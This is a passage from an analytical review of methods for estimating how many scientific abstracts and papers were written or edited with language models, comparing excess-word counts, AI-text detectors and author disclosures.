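| Hundreds of rare and common words | 80% | 98% | 87.2% | 7.2% | 36% |

The tighter bound assumes that every assisted abstract contains a marker word. This is far from true for a single word but nearly true for hundreds of words, where the bound comes close to 40%. The frequency gap shrinks in the last row because most human abstracts also contain at least one of the words.

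Holzwarth and colleagues grouped the 379 style words from the PubMed study into 19 sets, each containing all the words below a certain frequency. They fitted a straight line to each set's frequency from 2018 to 2022, extended it, and calculated the tighter bound. They dropped sets with a standard error above 2.5 points and used the highest remaining bound as the estimate. In a simulation with 100,000 documents and 500 marker words, the estimate was within two points of the true share at every level from 0% to 100%. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, which have to be guessed in real data.

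The estimates for real papers were:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Introduction to discussion | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 31% for 2024 abstracts is more than twice the 13.5% from PubMed. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequency gap, which always underestimates the share. The two studies also used different papers. The newer one covers 1.19 million open-access articles from PubMed Central, a free archive, and includes only those with the standard four sections.

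Most of these are journal articles, and only 1.8% are preprints. The largest sources are *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*. The results don't carry over directly to arXiv, where the subjects differ and papers appear sooner. Gray suggests that a journal article may be six to twelve months old when it comes out, so many of the December 2025 articles probably date from the first half of that year. If AI use was still rising, preprints posted that December would show more of it.

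### When the tighter bound is too high

The tighter bound can exceed the true share even if the baseline is exactly right. It assumes that authors who use a model would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else. Suppose half of the papers come from authors who, without a model, would use at least one marker word in 90% of their papers, and half from authors who would do so in 70%. The expected frequency is 80%. If everyone in the second group uses a model that always adds a marker word, and nobody in the first group uses a model, the observed frequency is 95%. The tighter bound is then 15/20, or 75%, but the true share is 50%. The frequency gap, 15%, is still below the true share.

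Real authors may resemble this example. In 2022, marker words appeared in 92% of full papers from countries where most people speak English as a first language and in 79% of those from other countries. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from the English-speaking countries and 72% of the rest show signs of a model's help. Weighting these figures by group size gives 61%, but the estimate for the whole corpus, using the same words, is 68%. The comparison is rough because the group sizes cover all years from 2017 and some papers list no country, but the difference is in the same direction as in the example. The simulation could not have revealed the problem because it gave all simulated authors the same word frequencies.

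### Counts from other journal articles

Gray used Dimensions, a database that allows full-text searches of papers in all fields. For the baseline, Gray assumed that a word group's frequency would grow in 2023 and 2024 as fast as in its fastest year between 2017 and 2022, which allows generously for ordinary change. In 2024, the number of papers with at least two of eight marker words exceeded this baseline by about 730,000, or 12% of all papers. The same search in titles and abstracts gave only 1.4%, because few abstracts are long enough to include two unusual words. Both figures are frequency gaps, so they are underestimates for the reasons given above.

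*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) measures how often each of 7.3 million articles from four large publishers uses 228 words that became much more common after 2022. Siler compares the distribution of these rates with the distribution before ChatGPT, and estimates from the shift that 57% of articles from 2025 show a language model's influence, up from 12% in 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that 57% is too low, because the method counts an AI-assisted article as human-written if its rate was already common among human authors.

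### How much a baseline error matters

All of these studies rely on a prediction of human writing after 2022. Geng and colleagues tested such a prediction by fitting straight lines to word frequencies in arXiv abstracts from 2015 to 2021, and the lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. This gives some support for extending a trend by one year. An estimate for December 2025 extends the trend by three years, and later estimates will be even further from 2022, the last year in which anyone could check the prediction.

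The effect of a wrong prediction depends on how common the words already were. The table shows what happens to the tighter bound if the human frequency is really one percentage point higher than predicted. For full papers, the expected frequencies are worked back from the published estimates:

| | Observed | Expected | Tighter bound | Bound if the human frequency is one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
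| "These", abstracts, December 2025 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 24% |
| Large word set, all full papers, 2025 | 95% | 84.4% | 68% | 66% |
| Large word set, full papers from English-speaking countries, 2025 | 96% | 93.7% | 37% | 25% |

In the last row, only about 6% of papers were expected to contain no marker word, so the whole estimate depends on how many of those papers gained one. A large word set therefore brings the bound closer to the truth if the baseline is right, but a small error in the baseline distorts the estimate much more.

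### Astronomy preprints

Saad and Ting treat the baseline as uncertain and report results under three assumptions about it. Unlike the corpora in the biomedical studies, theirs is made up of preprints, 207,111 astronomy papers posted to arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026. They analyse the main text and use 38 marker words from earlier studies.

They also count how often the words occur relative to the length of the text, not only whether one appears. Suppose that human authors use two marker words per 1,000 words and assisted authors use six. A main text of 2,500 words, about the median in the corpus, would then contain about 5 marker words without AI assistance and 15 with it, so the two cases are fairly easy to tell apart. A 200-word abstract would contain 0.4 or 1.2 on average, and about two-thirds of the human abstracts and 30% of the assisted ones would contain none. This is why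 the intervals were about twice as wide when Saad and Ting ran the same model on the abstracts.

Counts of marker words alone don't reveal the share of assisted papers. If marker words are 1.5 times as common as before, half of the authors may be using them at twice the normal rate, or a quarter of them at three times the normal rate. To choose between such explanations, Saad and Ting needed papers known to be assisted, and they found 392 whose authors disclose using a language model. Their search had to exclude mentions of the Gemini telescopes and astronomers named Claude. These papers show how much a model raises the rate of marker words, and papers from before 2020 show the normal human rate.

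Without the 392 papers, the same model attributed 57% of papers to AI on the basis of words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to favor. But the calibration rests on few papers in the early years, with only 26 disclosing papers from 2023 and 38 from 2024. It also assumes that authors who disclose their use of a language model use marker words at the same rate as those who don't disclose it. If those who don't disclose remove more of the marker words, the estimated share is too low.

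The three assumptions concern how often human authors would have used marker words after 2020:

| Assumed human rate after 2020 | Estimated share of assisted papers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keeps rising as it did before 2020 | 54% |
| Follows the change in ten neutral astronomy words | Between 54% and 80% |
| Stays at its 2020 level | 80% |

Saad and Ting prefer the 54% estimate because marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, and a continued rise explains part of the later increase without any AI. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 46% to 62%, narrower than the 26-point spread between estimates under the different assumptions. More papers would narrow the interval but not the spread. Their preferred assumption gives 20% for 2024 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

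The estimate for 2025 stayed at or above 36% in all the variants they tried. Some of the figures they give for these checks are inconsistent, including a change that "lowers" the estimate from 54% to 56%, so the checks are weaker support than they appear. The gap with disclosure is still clearly large, since even 36% would be more than forty times the 0.81% of 2025 papers that disclose using a model.

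They also tested whether marker words reflect style in astronomy. They searched the papers from 2023 and 2024 for words that had become more common in all eight subfields. This excluded terms that spread because of a discovery, such as the vocabulary of pulsar timing, which became more common after astronomers detected a background of gravitational waves in 2023. Of the 34 words they found, 32 were still at least 20% above their expected rate in 2025 and 2026, years they had not used to choose the words. This partly answers the objection that excess-word studies choose their words to fit the result.

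### Fading markers

Saad and Ting found that assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but 1.5 times by 2026. "Delve" became less common after the middle of 2024, while "underscore" and "notably" kept rising. An analyst who assumed a constant ratio of 3.5 would read the weaker signal as a fall in AI use. Saad and Ting's model lets the ratio change each quarter, using papers that disclosed AI use as a guide.

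Weaker markers also make errors in the baseline matter more. If the true share is 54% and AI text uses marker words 3.5 times as often as human text, those words are 2.35 times as common in the whole corpus as in human writing. At a ratio of 1.5, they are only 1.27 times as common. If the analyst's baseline is 5% too high, the estimated share falls to about 50% in the first case and 42% in the second. Recent years are also furthest from the last reliable baseline. Saad and Ting's model could recover the true share from artificial data even at a ratio of 1.5, but their test, like the biomedical simulation, assumed that the baseline was known.

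They think the markers are fading because authors have learned to avoid them. Another cause is that authors have moved to newer models, which use "delve" less often. Geng and colleagues found that "furthermore" rose sharply in arXiv abstracts and then returned almost to its old trend, perhaps because many authors had switched to GPT-5 nano or similar models. Either cause would weaken a word list compiled in 2024, so an analyst would have to keep updating it.

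### Longer papers and neutral words

Saad and Ting also argue that the method of Holzwarth and colleagues breaks down on full papers. Applied to the astronomy papers with the 38 marker words, it gave a share of 47% for 2025. With ten words that have no connection to AI, such as "galaxy", "sample" and "temperature", it gave 51%.

Their explanation is that papers have grown longer. The median length of the main text rose from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper has more chances to contain any given word. If a set of words occurs on average once in 3,000 words, the chance that a paper of *L* words contains at least one of them is 1 − e^(−*L*/3,000), which is 78% at 4,500 words and 88% at 6,400. If an analyst used 78% as the baseline for the longer papers, the tighter bound would be 47%, even though nobody's style had changed.

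Holzwarth and colleagues, however, extend the earlier trend instead of using a fixed baseline. If papers had been growing longer at a steady pace, that trend would already include most of the effect of length. It would even overshoot, because the chance of finding a word rises more slowly as it nears 100%. Length can therefore explain the 51% only if papers grew faster after the years used for the trend.

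Another possible cause is that nearly every astronomy paper contains at least one of the ten neutral words. If the trend predicted 99.0% and the true figure was 99.5%, the tighter bound would be 0.5/1.0, or 50%, from a difference of half a percentage point. Holzwarth and colleagues discard word sets with large standard errors to avoid this, and they also discard any with an expected frequency of 99.9% or more. Saad and Ting do not mention applying either rule in their test. The 51% may therefore be better evidence of a badly chosen word set than of errors in the published biomedical estimates, but it shows how easily the formula can go wrong on long texts.

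Holzwarth and colleagues provide a better test of the length explanation, because they repeated their analysis on random passages of 255 words from each section. A passage of fixed length gains no extra chances to contain a marker word when papers get longer. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| | Whole section | Random 255 words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
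| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

Longer papers cannot explain the growth in AI use, because the estimate for random passages from the main text rose from 7% in 2023 to 40% in December 2025. The abstract figures are almost the same in both columns, so longer papers do not affect them either.

The 89% and 40% figures measure different things, so the drop between them is weaker support for Saad and Ting than it looks. If a model rewrote only the discussion, the paper counts as assisted, but a random passage will usually come from another section. The estimate for the discussion is more informative. If 68% of random passages from discussions show a model's influence, at least 68% of papers do, whatever their length. Growing length could therefore account for at most the 21 points between 68% and 89%, provided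 the baseline for the discussion passages is right.

The 40% estimate is probably too low. The average of the four sections' passage estimates, weighted by median section length, is about 49%. A random passage from the whole text should give nearly the same figure, so these estimates can be wrong by more than their published standard errors of two to four points.

Gray also tested the neutral words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which had a surplus of 0.6% in full papers from 2024, compared with 12% for the marker words. Those papers come from all fields and many do not mention a colour, so the frequency was far below 100% and had room to rise. The generous baseline would also have hidden some growth in length. The result suggests that growing length does not always produce a large false surplus, and that the choice of words and baseline matters more.

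### Authors who pick up or avoid marker words

An author who reads many machine-written papers may start to write "crucial" more often without using a model. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell this influence apart from direct use, but they expect it to be smaller and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues take the same view, though they point to some evidence that people have begun to use such words in speech.

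The size and speed of the change make it unlikely that imitation explains most of it. Imitation alone would have had to raise the share of abstracts containing "these" 17 points above its trend in three years. From 2013 to 2019, no word in the biomedical abstracts exceeded its expected share by more than one point in any year. But those years are an imperfect guide, because scientists had not yet read so much text with the same few stylistic patterns. Even a modest amount of imitation could distort the estimates for groups whose papers nearly always contained a marker word, such as authors from English-speaking countries.

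*Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) reports that five synonyms of "crucial" also became more common in PubMed abstracts, though less sharply than "crucial" itself. If authors had merely replaced "essential" with "crucial", the synonyms would have become rarer. The increase could come from models that tend to use emphatic adjectives in general, or from people who have picked up the habit from reading. AI can therefore affect words that are not on any list of AI-associated words. If an analyst uses such words as neutral controls, the baseline will be too high and the estimated share too low. Saad and Ting warn that their own controls may have this problem.

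When authors avoid the telltale words, the estimate falls. Several studies reported these words in March and April 2024, and Gray notes that the best-publicised ones stopped rising or became less common in preprints at about that time, while less famous markers continued to rise. Some authors were probably deleting "delve" from text that a model had written, which hides assisted papers. Others may have stopped using the word in papers they wrote without a model, and this lowers the estimate by pushing the true human rate below the predicted one. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at spotting and removing unnatural words. This would exaggerate the difference between Britain, where the gap in 2024 was about 5%, and China, where it was about 20%.

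Words that have become rarer may be harder to manipulate. Geng and colleagues found that "the" and "of" have clearly declined in arXiv abstracts, as expected from the models' tendency to use them less. An author can delete "delve" from a draft, but Gray points out that restoring missing words naturally is much harder. A drop in "the" is also less likely to come from conscious imitation, although people could still pick up a style with fewer articles from what they read. The excess-word estimates described here use only words that became more common, so they omit this evidence.

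## Machine-like writing compared with actual use of AI tools

Detectors, mixture estimates and excess-word counts all measure how an abstract is worded, but most people who quote the results want to know how it was produced. Authors hide their use of a model when they delete "delve" from a machine-written draft, and some who never used one write "delve" because they picked it up from reading. How closely the wording reflects the tool's use depends on what the author asked it to do.

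### What each kind of use leaves in the text

The simplest case is an abstract that a model drafts from the finished paper. When Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from 642 articles, Pangram flagged 97% of them and GPTZero flagged about 85%. Authors can try to hide such a draft with a humanizer, a program that rewords machine text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the new abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, neither detector flagged more than 4%.

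Asking a model to rework a human draft is probably more common than having it write the whole abstract. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the program to change the user's own text. The content of a reworked abstract comes from the author and much of the wording from the model, so whether AI "wrote" it is a matter of definition. Detectors are likely to flag it if the model changed a lot.

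If a tool only corrects the grammar, nearly all of the author's wording survives and a detector is unlikely to flag the abstract. If an author writes the abstract in Korean and has a model translate it into English, a detector may well flag it because the model chose every English word, even though the author composed every sentence. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector over manuscripts sent to cancer journals and report that they could not distinguish translation from editing or full generation.

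Detectors can't identify AI use that leaves no trace in the prose, such as when a model finds a counterexample or writes simulation code and the author then writes the paper alone. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, describes using language models fairly often for a variety of research tasks in mathematics.

Many mathematics papers disclose AI use without mentioning help with language or formatting. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers the 32,944 papers posted to arXiv's mathematics categories between 1 March and 20 August 2026. A language model searched each paper for statements about AI and found 3,575 whose authors disclosed using it. Of these, 1,467 (41%) mentioned no help with language or formatting. Authors reported help with code or computation in 1,229 papers and with constructing proofs in 1,225. In some of the 1,467, authors may also have used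 a model on their prose without mentioning it.

Some authors write like a language model without using one. Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 pre-ChatGPT journal abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so such writing was very rare then. Nobody can measure how common it is now among authors who have read thousands of machine-written abstracts.

An invented corpus of 1,000 abstracts shows what these cases do to a count. The first two flag rates are Pangram's on rewrites of old abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues, and the others are guesses:

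| How the abstract came about | Abstracts | Flag rate | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model drafted it from the paper | 60 | 97% | 58 |
| A model rewrote the author's draft | 200 | 64% | 128 |
| A model translated the author's text | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| A tool corrected the grammar | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| AI helped only with ideas, code or reading | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| The author used no AI | 400 | 1% | 4 |
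| All abstracts | 1,000 | 21.6% | 216 |

The detector flags 21.6% of the abstracts. A model drafted 6% of them, and 60% have authors who used AI. The detector's figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of the share written by AI and far too low as an estimate of the share whose authors used AI.

The Rogan-Gladen correction does not settle which number is right, because the error rates also depend on the definition. If "machine-written" means drafted by a model, the detection rate is 58 of 60, the false positive rate is 158 of 940 (16.8%), and the corrected share is 6%. If it means any use of AI, the detection rate is 212 of 600, the false positive rate is 1%, and the corrected share is 60%. An analyst who has tested the detector only on old abstracts and on rewrites of them would use a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 64%, and get 33%. That is close to the 30% of abstracts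 whose wording came mostly from a model, which is the quantity most published estimates approximate.

### Refined abstracts as errors or as correct detections

Whether a flag on an edited abstract is a mistake was the central question for Karr and colleagues, who were thinking of students accused of misconduct. They gave Gemini 3 Flash three tasks for each of their 642 abstracts, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. It refined the abstract with nothing else to go on, refined it with the whole article for context, or wrote a new one from the article without seeing the original. The table gives the percentage that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

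| | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0 | 14.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4 | 80.1 | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| Refined with the article for context | 80.1 | 82.1 | 45.4 | 51.2 |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4 | 97.3 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

To turn these percentages into error rates, Karr and colleagues needed a true label for every text. Nobody had recorded these labels, so they used proxies, labeling every original as human and every rewrite as AI. An original from 2024 may already have been written or edited with ChatGPT, so they report the 14.9% as a flag rate, not a false positive rate.

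The refined abstracts raise a different problem, because either label can be defended, depending on how much AI help is permitted. When the model refined old abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of them as AI. If the right label is "AI", these are correct detections and the other 35.6% are misses. If it is "human", because a person had the ideas and wrote the draft, the same 64.4% are false positives. Karr and colleagues report the figure both ways and call the second version the "AI-assisted false-positive risk".

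They describe this help as the kind of light editing that guidelines allow, and conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than evasion with a humanizer. But their prompt was not very light, since it asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human-like and change at least something. They acknowledge that nothing limited the model to correcting grammar, so the rates of 64–80% for Pangram and 38–49% for GPTZero apply to rewriting. An author who used a model only to fix articles and verb endings would probably face a much lower risk.

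Pangram flagged 80.1% of the refined abstracts from 2023–2025 but only 64.4% of those from 2013–2015, with the same model and prompt. A model had probably already written or edited some of the recent originals. If the 14.9% that Pangram flagged before refinement all stayed flagged, and it flagged the rest at the 2013–2015 rate, the total would be 70%. The other ten points could come from authors who had used AI too lightly for Pangram to flag, or from a change in how people write.

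### Detectors that grade the extent of editing

A detector that can only output "human" or "AI" cannot accurately classify an abstract refined with AI. The EditLens method, which Pangram has since adopted, instead estimates how much a model changed the text. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work at Pangram Labs, took human-written texts from before the spread of language models and had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them. They collected 303 editing instructions and reserved some to test the detector on instructions not used in training.

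Thai and colleagues then measured the size of each edit in two ways. The first converts the original and the edited version into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculates a distance from the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Edits with a distance below 0.03 were treated as too small to count. The second method counts how many phrases in the edited version closely match a phrase in the original. It does not count deletions, so an abstract that a model only shortened by removing sentences would count as unedited. That could matter for arXiv, where the length limit gives authors a reason to ask for cuts.

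Three people who read a lot of AI text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the one in each pair with more AI editing. Their choices agreed with the distances at 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Thai and colleagues trained EditLens, a language model with 24 billion parameters, to predict how far an edited text is from its earlier draft using the edited version alone. This makes the method usable on preprints, since only the author has the earlier draft. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the Pangram detector of the time. They found that this older Pangram best separated human text from text with any AI involvement at a threshold of 0.001. It must have given many edited texts a score of almost zero, so counts made with it at an ordinary threshold left those texts out.

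The score should respond to AI editing, not to editing in general. A model's edits raised the score of human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of AI-generated text by only 0.05. Human experts' edits lowered the score of AI-generated text by 0.33 on average.

The training texts were product and business reviews, stories, educational web pages and news articles, with no scientific abstracts. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* provides an outside test of two smaller versions of EditLens on five kinds of text, including arXiv abstracts. The better version caught 91% of AI-edited texts at a threshold that flagged 5% of human ones. The area under its curve was 0.97 for distinguishing edited text from human text but 0.85 for distinguishing it from fully generated text, so it was better at detecting AI use than at judging its extent.

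The same study explains why detectors trained on generated text can miss edited text. Fully generated text differs from human text mainly in having a more varied vocabulary and using its words more evenly. Editing by a model barely increased the variety and made word use slightly less even. Its largest effect was to lower the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, in favor of words such as "the" and "of". Edited text therefore does not simply fall between human and generated text. A classifier built on 14 such features scored 0.97 at separating generated text from human text, but only 0.80 at separating edited text from human text.

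A single score still hides how the editing is spread through a text. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split it into two parts, and predict both for every word:

*S* = *Q* × *M*

*Q* is the share of words that a model affected, *M* is the average size of the change to those words, and *S* is the overall amount of editing. If a model replaced 160 words of a 200-word abstract with near-synonyms, *Q* would be 0.8, *M* might be 0.25 and *S* would be 0.2. If it left 160 words alone and wrote 40 new ones, *Q* would be 0.2, *M* would be 1 and *S* would again be 0.2. An editor would probably judge the two abstracts differently.

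Bao and colleagues made the training labels by aligning each edited text with its original. Unchanged words counted as unedited, replacements got a larger value the less they resembled the words they replaced, and insertions got the maximum of 1. The detector gave an edited word a higher score than an unedited one in 88.5% of comparisons. It was less good at judging how much a word had changed, with a rank correlation of 0.38 across replaced words. When they tested it on texts that a model had polished more and more heavily, *Q* rose steadily while *M* stayed about the same, which suggests that a model asked for more polishing mainly edits more words.

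The model was trained on the EditLens texts, so its training data also contains no abstracts. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, instead sorts texts into four classes by whether a person or a model wrote them and whether a person or a model edited them. This separates human drafts that a model polished from machine drafts that a person disguised.

Grading abstracts on a scale lets an analyst report several shares instead of one. Suppose half the abstracts in a corpus score 0.2 and the rest score 0. The average score is 10%, the share with any detectable editing is 50%, and the share scoring at least 0.5 is zero. An analyst can avoid choosing among these figures by publishing the whole distribution.

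### What authors say about their own use

Surveys ask researchers about AI use instead of inferring it from wording, but their answers are hard to convert into a share of papers. In the September 2023 surveys that Gray cites, 25–30% of researchers said they had used AI to help write manuscripts. If each of them did so for one paper in three, the chance that a given researcher used AI on a given paper would be about 10%. For a paper with four authors acting independently, the chance that at least one used it would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. People interested in AI may also be more likely to answer such a survey, and people uneasy about using it may deny doing so.

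Disclosures in papers avoid the conversion because each statement belongs to one paper. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) can compare these statements with a detector's results because its journals ask for them. Evanko and Di Natale, of the AACR, analysed 46,500 abstracts sent to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 0.22% of the abstracts submitted before October 2022 and 23% of those from 2024. In *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, Price (2025) quotes *Nature* as reporting that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it.

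The *Nature* report of the same title also gives figures for 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025. Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36%, and 9% disclosed AI use. Even if every manuscript that disclosed AI use had a flagged abstract, three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts would have had no disclosure. The true proportion is probably higher. If Pangram flagged only 40% of the manuscripts that disclosed AI use, as a detector did at *JAMA Network Open*, about nine in ten flagged manuscripts would have had no disclosure, and 41% of all manuscripts would have had a flag, a disclosure or both.

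Some of these authors may not have broken any rule. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), which cover abstracts for its meetings but not journal papers, require disclosure when AI produces new text. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by an editing company, authors may use AI to revise or translate text they wrote themselves. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell these two uses apart with their detector. It could therefore flag an author who had a model polish an abstract and, under the meeting rule, did not have to disclose it.

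Disclosure rates also depend heavily on how authors are asked:

| Papers | Share that disclose using AI |
|---|---|
| Papers since 2023 in a study by Peking University | 0.1% |
| Astronomy preprints, 2025 | 0.81% |
| Manuscripts sent to BMJ journals, April 2024 | 4.5% |
| Manuscripts sent to BMJ journals, October 2024 | 7.3% |
| Papers at the language-processing conference EMNLP | 40% |
| Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR | 64% |

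The BMJ figures come from the blog Awesome Capital (2026) and the conference figures from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). Computer scientists may use language models more than doctors and astronomers, but they are unlikely to use them several hundred times as much as the authors in the first row. EMNLP includes a question about AI in its checklist, and ICLR collects free-text statements. An author who has to answer a question at submission is more likely to mention a chatbot than one who must decide alone whether to add a sentence to the acknowledgments.

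A required statement can also become a formality. The study of the two conferences found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It lists all the details a good statement should have, but it gives little information about the actual use of AI tools in any of those papers.

Searching papers for disclosures of AI use can also produce false matches. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), the Peking University study, looked for the names of AI tools near words such as "use" and "assist", and the researchers had to filter out many papers that described AI as part of an experiment. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that this left 76 disclosures in more than 75,000 papers, or one for every 40 papers that the researchers suspected of using AI. If both figures refer to the same papers, the suspected ones number about 3,000,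 or 4% of the total. Kobak and colleagues estimate that AI was used in at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts, so the real gap between use and disclosure could be much wider than forty to one.

Many authors who use AI have reasons not to disclose it. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), a post on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to say so in a paper for fear of how readers will judge them. The post attributes this partly to a culture in pure mathematics that treats ideas as personal property. Because of this reluctance, disclosures give only a lower limit on AI use, and that limit shifts as attitudes change.

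Mathematics papers posted to arXiv in the summer of 2026 seem to show this movement. Jin and colleagues found that the share of papers disclosing help with language or formatting rose from 4.1% in May to 14.3% in August. Over the same months, the share of mathematical prose passages flagged by Huang and colleagues' detector rose only from 20.3% to 23.1%. The flagged share was 4.9 times the disclosed share in May and 1.6 times in August.

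The simplest explanation is that mathematicians who already used models became more willing to admit it. The detector may also have missed a growing amount of prose by newer models, which would hide a real rise in use. Jin and colleagues rely on a language model to read each paper and have not finished checking its answers by hand, but its errors would have to change a lot between May and August to produce the rise they measured.

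### What an abstract reveals about its paper

Authors use AI models more in some sections of a paper than in others. Evanko and Di Natale expected abstracts to contain the most AI text, and in manuscripts from 2024 they found AI text in 23% of abstracts but only 10% of methods sections. At most 44% of the manuscripts with flagged abstracts could therefore also have had flagged methods sections. In the arXiv check by Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram flagged the full text of 57.9% of the papers whose abstracts it had flagged. A machine-written abstract is thus weak evidence about whether the rest of the paper is machine-written.

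A paper with a human-written abstract may still contain machine-written text elsewhere. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran Pangram on the main text, excluding methods sections, of papers from 13 biomedical journals. Pangram scores overlapping passages of several hundred words, so it can find one machine-written passage in an otherwise human-written paper.

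Pangram flagged no passage in any of 1,000 papers from 2021, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the false positive rate at no more than about 0.3% of papers. To measure misses, the study removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from 10 human-written papers and had models write a replacement from the rest. Pangram caught every replacement by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.1, which had just been released, it labeled 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions as fully AI-generated. Models wrote all of these sections from scratch, so the test doesn't measure how often Pangram detects prose that a model only polished.

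Of the papers published in 2025, 12.4% had at least one flagged passage, while papers from 2022 to 2024 had almost none. The result for 2024 is hard to reconcile with the results of the AACR, whose detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted that year. Papers often appear a year or more after submission, and the AACR rejected flagged manuscripts without review more often than others, so fewer of them would have been published. Passages of several hundred words are also longer than most abstracts, so a passage that contains a rewritten abstract may also contain human-written text.

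The gap is even larger when the estimate comes from excess words. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 show a model's influence between introduction and discussion, about six times the 12.4%. The two studies drew on different journals, but the main reason for the gap is probably that polishing a few sentences can add a marker word to a paper without making any long passage look machine-written. The 12.4% is closer to the share of papers with a passage that a model mostly wrote, and the 77% is closer to the share in which a model changed any of the text.

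In the most selective journals, such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, Pangram flagged very few papers, and the passages it flagged were almost always near the end, in the closing remarks or the limitations paragraph. A detector run only on the abstracts would have classified these papers as human-written.

Flags also clustered by laboratory. Six of the 5,077 papers from 2025 appeared to be fully AI-generated, and none of the six disclosed any use of AI. Pangram flagged passages in 16 of the 18 other papers that their senior authors published that year, compared with about two expected at the average rate of 12.4%. Random errors would not cluster this way. A group whose own style resembles a model's could in principle produce the same pattern, and running Pangram on papers that the same laboratories published before 2022 would test that.
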